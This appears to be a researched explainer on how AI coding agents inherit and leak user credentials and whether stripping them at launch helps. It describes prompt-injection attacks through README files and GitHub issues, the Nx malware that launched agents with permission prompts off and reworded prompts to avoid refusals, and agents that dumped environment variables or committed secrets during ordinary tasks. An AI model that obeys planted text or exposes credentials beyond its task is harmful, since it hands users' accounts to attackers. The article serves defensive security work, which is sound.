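# Removing a User's Credentials Before an AI Agent Starts

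## What an AI agent inherits from the user who starts it

An AI coding agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as reading files, running commands, editing code and calling online services. People commonly start agents like OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code by typing the agent's name in a terminal. The agent then runs under the user's own account and can usually read whatever the user can read. That includes credentials (also called secrets), which are values that prove identity to another system, such as a password, an SSH private key for logging in to servers, or an API token for calling an online service.

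Many of the credentials an agent inherits from its user are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds a copy until they expire or someone revokes them. One response is stripping, which means removing a credential, before the agent or its commands run, from what they can read. Operating systems have long given a program the rights of the person who runs it, so how much there is to strip depends on what that person can access.

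### The harness and its subprocesses

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, sends it requests and carries out the actions specified in its output. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the Codex harness as a loop that takes the user's input and uses the model to generate either replies or tool calls, which are structured requests for actions.

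Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. The harness sends the request to the model, perhaps with some project files. The model returns a tool call, such as a shell command that runs the tests. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, this repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool call.

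To run the shell command, the harness starts a new program, called a subprocess. On Linux and macOS, it typically does this by copying its own process (fork) and loading the new program into the copy (exec). The subprocess inherits the user's identity. It also inherits the harness's environment variables, which are named values that a process passes to the programs it starts, unless the harness supplies a different set. If a user's shell start-up file sets a variable containing an API token, the shell passes the token to the harness, the harness passes it to the test runner, which has no use for it, and the test runner passes it to any script that a test calls.

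An agent can usually read its user's files too, but this access depends on a different check. When a process opens a file, the operating system compares the account the process runs under with the file's owner and permissions. An SSH private key normally has permissions that let only its owner read it. This blocks other people's accounts on the machine but not programs the owner runs. Traditional Unix permissions have no setting that lets a user read a file but blocks an agent running under the same account.

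Harnesses can narrow this inheritance, but may not do so by default. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured, so it can reach authentication keys once the user approves a prompt or it runs a shell command. Claude Code also offers a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network a process can reach. Anthropic states in its documentation that, by default, a sandboxed command can write in the working directory and its subfolders, but can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories.

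### Where the credentials sit

| Place | Example | How a program under the user's account reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`, a key for Anthropic's models | It receives them when it starts |
| Login files | `~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, `~/.aws/credentials` | It reads the file |
| Project `.env` files | A database password in the folder the agent is working on | It reads the file, often as part of the task |
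| Keychains | An API key in the macOS Keychain | It asks the operating system, which may first ask the user |
| The SSH agent's socket | The socket that the variable `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` points to | It asks the SSH agent to sign a login |
| The cloud metadata address | 169.254.169.254 on Amazon's virtual machines | It makes a web request from inside the machine |

Agent Safehouse's *Claude Code -- Sandbox Analysis Report* infers from the product's change log and public documentation that Claude Code's own key can be stored in the Anthropic variable or the Keychain entry.

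The SSH agent is a background program, unrelated to AI, that holds unlocked private keys in memory and signs login requests with them. A program that can reach its socket (the channel through which other programs talk to it) can log in to the user's servers without reading a key. The cloud metadata address exists only inside a rented virtual machine, where the cloud provider answers requests with temporary credentials for whatever role the machine has. Deleting every key file from the disk does not disable either one.

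A machine often also holds several copies of the same credential. The best evidence comes from an attack in November 2025, when a second wave of the Shai-Hulud malware spread through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and collected secrets from each machine that installed an infected package. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, rescanned the stolen data and found 33,185 unique secrets across 6,943 machines (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). At least 3,760 of the secrets were still valid at the time of the analysis. Each valid secret appeared in roughly eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, build outputs and tool caches, so removing a token from one known file may leave about seven copies behind.

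About 59% of the machines in the sample were build servers, not personal workstations. The full report gives the share of machines with more than ten secrets as about 30%, but GitGuardian's web page for the same report gives 44%. The histogram on the web page supports the higher figure, since 3,869 of the 6,943 machines fall in its lowest band and the other 44% fall above it.

### How a credential gets out

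Hostile code running under the same account is the most direct cause. A package's install script runs as the user and can open the user's files, whether or not there is an AI agent on the machine. The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) cites the attack on LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, in which compromised packages took SSH keys, cloud credentials and API tokens from developers' machines. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that tools often keep plaintext credentials at predictable paths, which makes them easy to find. Agents add to the problem by installing packages themselves, and the Nx malware of August 2025 used agents already on the machine to look for secrets. Stripping a credential can keep it from a malicious package that the agent installs, but not from one that the user installs in another window.

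Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that steers the agent away from its user's instructions. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) gives a typical case in which an attacker writes a README file that suggests some shell commands as part of analysing the code. The agent runs them, the commands inherit the credentials in the environment, and their outbound requests carry those credentials to the attacker. The attack needs no hostile program, and all the software involved works as designed. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the attacker also doesn't have to interact with the agent directly, only to leave text where the agent will find it. Hostile text is hard to filter out because software documentation legitimately contains instructions, such as installation commands, so a filter has to guess which ones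 are hostile, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) explains.

An agent can also expose credentials through carelessness. While debugging a failed connection, it may print every environment variable or copy a password from `.env` into a test script to make the test pass. Goel calls such agents "benign but fallible".

Goel, who works at Microsoft, also ran a small experiment using an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with five tools that included a shell and a tool for web requests. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences and ten times with them. When secrets were stored in environment variables, they leaked into output, logs or network requests in all ten undefended runs. Removing them from the environment prevented leaks in all ten defended runs, and the agent still finished every task. When a repository file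 contained injected instructions, filtering the content reduced the number of runs with leaks from nine in ten to five in ten. The experiment tested only one model on synthetic tasks, and the lack of leaks from the cleaned environment was close to guaranteed, since an agent can't print a variable that isn't there. The tasks also evidently didn't need the secrets, which made removing them easier. The comparison is still useful because removing secrets worked much better than trying to filter out text that could lead to their theft.

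Whatever causes a leak, the credential has to leave by some route, most obviously a network request. Anthropic gives this as a reason for a sandbox to restrict the network as well as files, because a compromised agent could otherwise send out SSH keys.

A leak through text sent to the model provider is easier to miss. The harness includes each command's output in its next request to the model. Unless the model runs locally, any token that a command prints therefore reaches the provider's servers, even without an attack. A firewall doesn't help much, because the agent needs its connection to the model. The token also stays in the conversation, where the model can repeat it in a file or a later command.

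Logs and saved settings can keep copies of credentials after the session ends. Goel gives the example of a build tool that fails and writes API keys to an error log. A harness may save a transcript of the session or remember an approved command that contains a token. Trail of Bits adds that automated backups can copy configuration files to cloud storage, where the provider can read them, as can other users if the system is badly configured.

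More data exists on leaks through commits than through any other route. GitGuardian found that 3.2% of public GitHub commits listing Claude Code as co-author leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The rate for Claude Code commits peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the human level. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since a year's average can't exceed its highest month, so the doubling is approximate. The comparison also doesn't show who added the secrets. A person makes the final commit in these cases, and GitGuardian cautions against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool.

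### Exposure, misuse and the confused deputy

All of these routes lead to exposure, which means that someone obtains a credential. Misuse is an unwanted action taken with a credential's authority, and it can happen without anyone obtaining the credential. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a case from 2025 in which an attacker filed a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository. A user's agent read the issue, then read the user's private repositories and published their contents in a public pull request. The attacker never held the user's token, so replacing it afterwards would not have helped.

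The agent could do this because it had ambient authority, which a program can use because of where it runs, without requesting it or specifying which permission it is using. Goel describes an agent as a model, a set of tools, an environment and the privileges available there. Risk arises when those privileges exceed what the task requires and the tools expose them to untrusted input.

The problem is older than AI. Its usual name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The FORTRAN compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX, and the staff let it write there, no matter who ran it, so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed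 the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing information.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the person who ran it and its own special permission, with no way to specify which one it was using for which file. Checking file names wouldn't have solved this, because SYSX held other sensitive files and a user might have had a legitimate reason to send output there. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises access to it. A user who can't write to the billing file then has no capability for it to pass to the compiler. UT Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*, give a Unix version in which a launcher with limited authority opens the debug file itself and passes the open file to the compiler, so the compiler inherits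 only the access that someone chose to pass.

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, puts the condition formally. A privilege is a pair (o, r), an operation o on a resource r, and Priv(X) is the set of privileges that X has. A confused deputy occurs when there is a user U and a deputy D such that:

1. (o, r) is not in Priv(U);
2. (o, r) is in Priv(D);
3. U sends D a request;
4. D performs (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

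In the GitHub case, D is the agent and U is the stranger who wrote the issue, not the person who started the agent. The stranger couldn't read the private repositories, so they got the agent to read them. The definition fits if text in an issue counts as a request. It doesn't fit an agent that accidentally prints a token, since no outsider asked for anything. Gallo also explains why preventing theft doesn't prevent misuse. Some systems tie a token to a particular holder so that a stolen copy is useless, but the rightful holder can still use it for something the original request never authorised.

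### Four failure classes

Ganesan's paper, dated November 2026, is a proposal to give agents keys that secure hardware holds and never releases. Ganesan hasn't yet built the full system, but the paper's account of what goes wrong today doesn't depend on it. From five publicly analysed incidents it draws four classes of failure:

- **Ambient bearer secrets (F1).** The agent, its subprocesses and any other code on the machine can read the credentials, which then work from anywhere. The Shai-Hulud worm used stolen npm tokens in this way to publish itself in its victims' packages.
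- **In-agent controls (F2).** The safeguards run inside the process they are meant to restrain. In one set of exploits, settings files in a repository bypassed the prompts that ask whether to trust it.
- **Over-broad scope (F3).** Scope is the set of actions and resources a credential permits. In the GitHub case a single token covered every repository the user could reach. Ganesan counts excessive lifetime here as well.
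- **Missing attribution (F4).** A service can't tell the agent's actions from its user's, and nothing ties an action to the person who authorised it.

Stripping deals most directly with F1. It doesn't change the scope of any credential the agent keeps, which is why F3 matters so much for misuse. There is less evidence for F4 than for the others, since none of the five root causes Ganesan lists is a failure of attribution. Ganesan also chose the incidents to illustrate different mechanisms, so they aren't evidence of how common each class is.

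Ganesan cites a GitGuardian survey that found 28.65 million secrets newly leaked in public GitHub commits in 2025, and 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid. These numbers match the original survey. The 28.65 million figure isn't a count of working credentials, because GitGuardian checks validity for the detectors most prone to false alarms but counts matches from its more precise detectors without checking them. The total was 34% higher than in 2024, but public commits rose by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly.

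The Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from November 2024 and gives agents a common way to find and call outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, for example by connecting an agent to GitHub, a PostgreSQL database or the design service Figma. The harness passes the model's tool calls to the server, which usually needs a credential to carry them out. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required a credential and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens.

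Users often write that credential into the configuration file that lists the servers for the harness to run. According to GitGuardian, popular setup guides show them how, with examples such as a Figma key passed as a command-line argument or a database address that includes the username and password. If the user then commits the file with the project, the credential is public. GitGuardian verified that 2,117 of the secrets it found, or 8.8%, worked when it detected them. The true number may be higher, because many kinds of secret have no automatic check. Even if the user never commits the file, the agent can read it like any other. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands doesn't cover MCP servers.

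These numbers measure a habit of leaving credentials in plain files that an agent inherits, but none of them counts cases of an agent reading a secret on someone's laptop. Owners are also slow to revoke leaked credentials. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

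## How the Nx malware of August 2025 used installed agents to find secrets

Nx is a tool for building and testing JavaScript projects, and developers install it from npm millions of times a week. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions that collected credentials from the machines that installed them and posted them on GitHub. The attack became known as s1ngularity, after the repositories that held the stolen data. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, calls it one of the first documented cases of malware using a developer's own AI tools. Most of the theft didn't depend on those tools, so the case is a useful test of how much removing an agent's credentials can achieve.

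### The stolen publishing token

The attacker first stole the npm token that the Nx team used to publish its packages. The team's advisory, reprinted in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), traces the theft to a workflow (an automated job that GitHub runs for a repository) that the team added on 21 August. The workflow checked pull request titles by pasting each one into a shell command, so any shell code in a title would run. It also had a token that could write to the Nx repository, even when a stranger had opened the pull request.

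Someone pointed out the flaw on X that evening, and the team removed the workflow from its main branch the next day. But GitHub used the copy of the workflow on whichever branch a pull request targeted, and older branches still had it. On 24 August the attacker opened a pull request whose title contained code that the workflow ran with its token. That code started an altered version of the Nx publishing job, which sent the npm token to an outside address.

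This step fits Gallo's definition of a confused deputy well. The stranger had no permission to start the publishing job, so they used the title to make the workflow, which had permission, start it.

According to *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's postmortem for the Nx team, the team no longer publishes with npm tokens. npm now accepts releases from the project's own pipeline after a person approves them, so the pipeline has no long-lived npm token to leak.

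### What the install script did

The malicious packages carried an install script, which npm ran as soon as the installation finished. The copy that Kurmi published works in this order:

1. It records the environment variables it has inherited, along with the machine's name and operating system, and quits if the machine runs Windows.
2. It checks for three AI command-line tools: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q.
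3. It runs each one it finds, with an option that turns off the tool's requests for permission and a prompt asking for a list of files likely to hold secrets. The agent writes the file paths to a text file in the temporary folder.
4. It asks GitHub's command-line tool to print the user's login token, and copies the npm configuration file, which can hold an npm token.
5. It adds a shutdown command to the user's shell start-up files, so that each new terminal tries to switch the machine off.
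6. It opens every file on the agents' list and copies the contents.
7. If it has a GitHub token, it creates a public repository under the victim's account and uploads everything there.

The script used the agents only to list file paths. It opened the files itself, so no agent had to read a secret or have one in its environment. But the script did not search for SSH keys, `.env` files or cryptocurrency wallets itself, so in this version it could copy them only if an agent had listed them.

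Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that the attacker handed the search to installed agents because a prompt is flexible and unfamiliar to security software, so it may escape detection. Using a prompt also gives the malware more ways to fail. The attacker seems to have been experimenting, since Wiz found at least three versions of the prompt across the malicious releases. One version presented the search as an authorised security test, and Wiz links that wording to refusals by the models.

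Wiz thinks the attacker uploaded the data to the victims' own GitHub accounts to avoid running a server. This limited the theft, because the script could not send data from a machine that had no GitHub login. The script encoded the data but did not encrypt it, so anyone who found a repository could read it.

### How long it lasted and how many people it hit

According to the maintainers' timeline, the first malicious version of the main package appeared at 6:32 pm Eastern time, and npm removed all eight malicious versions at 10:44 pm, a little over four hours later. Two side packages stayed up until 6:20 the next morning. Kurmi's figure of about five hours and 20 minutes is longer because it counts until an Nx owner cut off the compromised account.

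GitGuardian (2025) recorded new leaks more than ten hours after npm had removed the main package. Saved copies of the package may explain some of these, and the advisory includes instructions for users to clear their package caches and for companies to purge their internal registries.

Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. Nx Console, the Nx team's extension for the VS Code editor, downloaded the latest version of Nx to check its version number, so just opening the editor could run the malware. OSV also lists AI agents among the less obvious ways an npm package can end up on a machine.

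Wiz and GitGuardian both analysed the stolen data, and their counts differ:

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Victims of the first wave | Over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories containing a secret |
| Secrets in the first wave | Over 2,000 | 2,349, about half still valid |
| Machines with an AI tool | About 50% | 33% |
| Private repositories made public in the second wave | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |
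| Secrets in those repositories | Thousands of valid credentials | 82,901, of which 11,168 were valid |

The figures differ partly because the companies counted different things. A user who installed the package twice could end up with two repositories, for example. GitGuardian also published its figures within days, while the attack was still unfolding. None of the counts includes people who ran the malware but had no GitHub token for it to use.

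The agents contributed little to these totals. GitGuardian found that the script called an AI tool on 366 machines but got the list of files on only 95. Wiz found that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but its default restriction to the working folder blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Other attempts failed because the tool was out of credit or misconfigured. Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

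Wiz counted more than 20,000 files stolen using the agents' lists, containing fewer than 100 valid secrets. That is less than a tenth of the valid secrets in the first wave, even by GitGuardian's lower count of about 1,100. Most of the credentials in these files were for AI services and cloud platforms, and Wiz saw no sign that the attacker had obtained any cryptocurrency data.

### The second wave

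The stolen GitHub tokens caused far more damage. GitHub began hiding the repositories of stolen data on the morning of 27 August, but this didn't revoke the tokens in them. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked about a day later. On 28 August attackers were using the tokens to rename victims' private repositories and make them public. Kurmi reports that the attackers also copied organisations' repositories into the compromised personal accounts, where the copies could remain after the organisations had secured the originals.

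Wiz counted at least 480 compromised accounts in this wave, two-thirds of them belonging to organisations. One organisation had more than 700 repositories exposed. On 31 August, attackers used two more accounts to publish over 500 repositories from another organisation. By then GitHub had revoked most of the leaked tokens, and only about 5% still worked.

By GitGuardian's figures, the second wave exposed about ten times as many valid secrets as the first, and the attackers didn't need an AI agent for it. The second wave shows the problem of over-broad scope that Ganesan describes, since attackers could use a login token from one developer's laptop to open an employer's private code and publish it, along with the credentials it contained.

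### Whether stripping would have helped

When a developer or an editor extension installed Nx, the script ran under the user's account and outside any sandbox, so it could read the user's files regardless of the agent's restrictions. Removing every credential from the agent's environment would not have changed the script's own environment or protected the GitHub token, which the script got by running GitHub's tool directly.

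Restricting which files the agent could see would have helped slightly more. Gemini's working-folder limit stopped some searches, and in the version Kurmi published, the script had no other way to find SSH keys. This protection was partly luck, because a few lines of ordinary code can search a home folder more reliably than a language model can. A rule that stops an agent from opening a key file may still let it see the file's name, which was all the script needed.

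The malware also started each agent with its permission prompts turned off. These prompts give little protection when any program running under the same account can launch the agent without them.

If the agent itself installs the package, the harness's credential stripping and any sandbox around the agent's commands also apply to the install script. The number of credentials this would have protected depends on which files and variables the harness covers.

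The better defence against Nx would have been to isolate the installation, whoever started it. If a developer had installed the package in a container with no credentials and with network access only to the npm registry, the script would have found no AI tools, no GitHub login and almost nothing in the environment. The script skips the upload when it has no GitHub token, and the network rule would have blocked the upload anyway.

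This is an inference from the published code and has not been tested directly, but one experiment supports the part about the network. Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, ran a malicious version in a GitHub workflow under its own monitoring product, which flagged connections to GitHub's servers that an ordinary package installation does not need to make.

Isolating the installation has limits too. The container needs the project's files, which may include a `.env` file with live passwords, and a project that uses private packages needs a credential to download them. Isolation would have contained the Nx script, which ran at installation, but malware could also wait in the package's normal code until the developer runs it outside the container. Protecting against that would require isolating the package every time it ran. Strumpflohner recommends keeping fewer credentials on development machines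 and avoiding plaintext tokens in configuration files, which helps in all of these cases.

### Credential thieves turn to AI tools' own files

The Nx script used AI tools to look for credentials. By 2026, thieves were also after the tools' own credentials. Infostealers are malware that collects passwords, browser sessions and similar data from a machine. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, Google's threat intelligence group reports that infostealer operators now also search the configuration files of AI development tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* adds that UNC6780, a group Google tracks, collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

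*New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) describes research by the security company Symantec on malware that previously targeted browsers, password managers and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware's newest version also takes Claude's main configuration file, Codex's configuration and `.env` files, and tokens for tools including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini.

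Over three months, Gen Digital, another security company, detected Amatera and Remus, two infostealers that target AI agents' data, among tens of thousands of its users. The figures are for detections, not successful infections, and those for the two infostealers may overlap. The files that the infostealers look for can include login tokens, MCP server credentials and past conversations. The conversations may show a thief what the credentials are for.

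Attackers steal keys for AI models partly because computing is expensive. They can resell a key or run up usage on the owner's account. Biometric Update reports that an attacker used an exposed dashboard to get an agent at METR, an AI research organisation, to reveal its model provider's key. The attacker used the key for about three weeks and consumed credits worth an estimated $600,000.

This kind of theft is hard to prevent by stripping credentials, because the harness needs one to reach its model. A tool can hide that credential from the commands the agent runs, but an infostealer elsewhere on the machine can still read it if it is stored in a file the user can read.

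Attackers have kept using installed AI applications as the Nx script did. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) reports on an intrusion that the security company Elastic investigated. The attacker, who already had access to the user's Mac, ran commands through the ChatGPT desktop application to read an internal infrastructure document and then the user's saved passwords. The case doesn't point to a flaw in the application.

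Elastic also found that in 27 confirmed infostealer cases, attackers logged in with stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection. Most of the GitHub tokens stolen through Nx still worked three days after the attack began, so revocation would have to be far faster to stop attackers who act that quickly.

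## Secrets that agents exposed during ordinary work

Malware carried out the Nx thefts, but agents have also exposed credentials during routine work that no attacker had interfered with, such as calling an online service or reviewing a colleague's code. The best-documented leak of this kind comes from a convenience feature in Claude Code that Apiiro, an application security company, studied in November 2026.

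### How an approval saved a secret

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most shell commands. As iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* explains, when a user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the harness adds a rule to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project's folder. When the model requests the same command again, the harness runs it without asking.

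GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows two kinds of permission rule that the file can hold, patterns and exact commands. The pattern `Bash(npm test:*)` permits any command that starts with `npm test`, and it contains no secret. The exact command is a complete web request to GitLab that includes an access token. The file is plain text, so anyone who gets a copy can read the token.

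Apiiro reproduced this with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic's current models at the time, and concluded that Claude Code, not the model, was the cause.

Users had noticed the problem much earlier, and iTnews traces their GitHub reports back to August 2025. Christian (2026), in *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, describes opening a settings file to fix an MCP server entry and finding 37 credentials from commands he had approved. A security professional writing for ironPeak had committed the settings file to a project, along with database passwords and API keys. The writer had glanced at each request for half a second before allowing it, so a secret in the middle of a long command was easy to miss.

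Claude Code does try to keep the file out of Git, the system developers use to record and share changes to a project. The first time it writes the file in a Git repository, it adds the filename to the user's personal list of files for Git to ignore, which stays on one computer. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro's report on the cases this misses: folders that later become repositories, copies of the project on other machines, and files that someone has already committed. Claude Code doesn't add the filename to the project's own `.gitignore` file, which is copied with the project.

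### What Apiiro found on GitHub

Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories from 1 to 3 November and found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). Of these copies, 1,122 (1.1%) contained at least one secret, with 1,379 different secrets among them.

More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. These included 379 database passwords and 122 keys for Supabase, a hosted database service. Apiiro also found 43 SSH logins for public servers, some with the administrator's password, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations also exposed secrets. One published the owner password for a medical-records app's database.

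Apiiro then also counted secrets in older versions of the file, settings files that teams share on purpose, and saved chat transcripts, which brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. The two totals cover different but overlapping material, so menow.fr's *Claude Code* warns against adding them together.

Apiiro judged the credentials by their format and context and did not test whether they worked, although one organisation it contacted confirmed that its key had been live. GitGuardian's separate count gives a better idea of how many were usable. It covered everything uploaded to GitHub between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including material that had since disappeared, and found 31,088 different credentials in 23,276 projects. Of these credentials, 5,343 (17%) worked when GitGuardian detected them.

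Agents also helped publish the files. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the settings file. Cybernews infers from this that Claude committed many of the files itself, but the co-author label doesn't show who decided to include them. GitGuardian's figures on co-authored commits have the same limitation.

Secret scanners, which search code for credentials, would have caught many of these leaks. Of the 1,122 files, gitleaks flagged 564 (50%) and TruffleHog flagged 643 (57%). Neither scanner flagged the remaining 215 (19%). The two scanners overlapped on only 300 files, so running both catches far more than running either one. Scanners mostly look for known formats, such as a provider's prefix or a long random string. A database password typed into a command may be an ordinary word, which both tools tend to miss. These hit rates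 depend on Apiiro having classified the files correctly, because its own list was the standard for comparison.

The file has also leaked through other channels. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* credits a LinkedIn post by Kirill Efimov, who had spotted the file in published npm packages. Lakera, a security company, then scanned about 46,500 packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of them included the file, and that 33 files across 30 packages contained credentials. GitGuardian found another 613 secrets in public images on Docker Hub, where developers share ready-to-run software. One token for Cloudflare, a web services company, appeared in 559 versions of a single image.

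Deleting the file from a project doesn't remove these copies or the older versions that Git keeps. Apiiro therefore advises developers to replace every credential the file has ever held before cleaning up. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a test that supports this advice. GitGuardian gave a simulated repository containing nine planted credentials to an agent that had no secret scanner. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them using ordinary developer tools. It recovered an Amazon key that the next commit had deleted.

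The agent in GitGuardian's test declined to use the credentials, but attackers' agents have used ones they found. In a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an agent found a leaked secret on GitHub, logged in with it and, five minutes after the search began, started copying data from a store of the victim's keys and passwords.

### Anthropic's response

Apiiro shared its findings with Anthropic before publishing them. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, then responded on Hacker News that Claude Code had not historically removed secrets because many good tools already did this. He added that the team was looking into how to prevent the problem.

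Cherny recommended secret scanning on GitHub and Claude Code's auto mode, which saves users from maintaining lists of approved commands. A reader pointed out that auto mode could lead to the same exposure, and Cherny agreed. He said the team planned to try making auto mode catch such commands and adding basic secret scanning to Claude Code, but that this might not fix the problem. Based on Apiiro's results, a scanner that relies on known formats would miss many of the passwords people put in commands.

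Cherny also argued that the exposed files must have been made by hand, because Claude Code tells Git to ignore any that it creates. GitGuardian disputes this because it checked about 3,000 occurrences, and in every one the secret was in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt produces. This is good evidence that Claude Code wrote the rules. The gaps in the ignore list could explain how the files got into Git without anyone making them by hand, though GitGuardian's check doesn't show how they got there.

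GitGuardian counted 12,535 leaks in April 2026, the highest monthly total, and 959 in October. It doesn't know why the number fell and says that is a question for Anthropic. Publicity from Apiiro's study can't be the cause, because the drop came before the study. A complete fix to Claude Code is also ruled out, because Apiiro could still reproduce the problem.

### Secrets in output, transcripts and memory files

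An agent can also expose a secret to its model provider by reading it. NordLayer, a security company, described such a case in November 2026. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer had asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file containing a GitLab access token, production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

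The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents went to the outside AI service. Then, in a fresh copy of the project that didn't have the file, the assistant retrieved every environment variable on the computer, which exposed more passwords and tokens. It told the engineer that it had leaked secrets into the session's output and suggested replacing them.

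That warning came only after the last and largest leak. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika points out that agents don't necessarily carry lessons from one session to the next. The project's instructions would also have sent each new session to the same file.

NordLayer is the only source for this case. It observed the sessions with its monitoring product, AI Scout, so it has a commercial interest in the story. The account is plausible because each step needed only the access agents normally have, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

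The harm from such a leak depends on what happens to the text after it leaves the machine. Dragos, another security company, tested this from July to November 2026 by sending AI providers nearly two million prompts containing unique bait credentials and links. No legitimate system would use the bait, so any attempt to use it meant someone had seen the prompt.

Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords* reports that data leaked from at least three providers. In the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred Amazon keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Dragos also found that several resellers on a marketplace for AI models could read and keep customers' prompts through standard logging. A setting meant to stop providers from storing prompts didn't always work.

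The experiment shows that people do steal and use secrets from prompts. It doesn't measure the risk for any particular provider, and the finding about resellers mostly doesn't apply to users who buy access directly from a model's developer.

Secrets from a conversation can also end up in files on the user's machine. Besides saved approvals, Apiiro found secrets in chat transcripts, agents' memory files (notes kept for later sessions), and project handover and deployment notes. It also found them in GitHub Copilot's automatic approval settings, so the problem isn't limited to Claude Code. Developers had committed all these files to GitHub. Apiiro recommends treating agents' folders and memory files as carefully as `.env` files.

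### METR's leaked model key

METR (2026) reports that an attacker stole one of its model API keys. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal virtual machine rented from Amazon. The machine held the key, which was for the account METR used for publicly available models. The researcher had deliberately put the agents' dashboard on the public internet, behind a Google login. But the dashboard was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI had written much of its code, and a flaw silently turned off the login, so anyone could reach the dashboard for several days.

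METR suspects that the attacker searched records of newly registered websites for names suggesting AI agents. The attacker prompted an agent to reveal its key and added an SSH key to the machine to keep access. Over three weeks, the attacker used computing credits worth about $600,000, which METR did not have to pay for because the model's developer had donated them.

Several things kept METR from noticing sooner. Its evaluations often use a lot of computing and produce many spurious errors, so neither looked unusual. The internal usage dashboard didn't show rate-limited requests to all users. The credits were free, so there was no budget to run out, and METR had no way at the time to limit spending on such a key. METR found no sign that the attacker had compromised anything besides this key. It has since added spending alerts where it can and clarified its rules about putting credentials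 on personal machines.

Attackers can find many similar keys. GitGuardian counted more than 1.2 million exposed secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* (2026).

### Which leaks stripping at launch would have prevented

Stripping credentials at launch can prevent a leak only if the credential is already present when the agent starts and the task doesn't need it. Some of these leaks meet both conditions, but most don't.

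| Leak | Where the secret came from | Would stripping at launch have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| NordLayer's assistant retrieved the environment variables | The user's environment | Yes |
| NordLayer's assistant read the configuration file | The project | Only by blocking a file that the task needed |
| Claude Code saved commands containing secrets | The user, a project file or the environment | Only if the agent had inherited the secret |
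| METR's agent revealed its model key | The researcher's machine | Possibly |
| Users committed secrets in MCP configuration files | The user | No |

The environment variables in the NordLayer case are the clearest example. If the harness had started the assistant's commands without those variables, there would have been nothing to retrieve, as in Goel's experiment.

The configuration file is harder to deal with because the assistant needed one of the credentials in it, the GitLab token. If the file had been blocked, the engineer might have pasted the token into the conversation. Putting the token in its own file would have kept the production passwords and the other credentials out of those 10 sessions. The token would still have been exposed, but a leak would have done less damage if the token had given access only to the relevant project.

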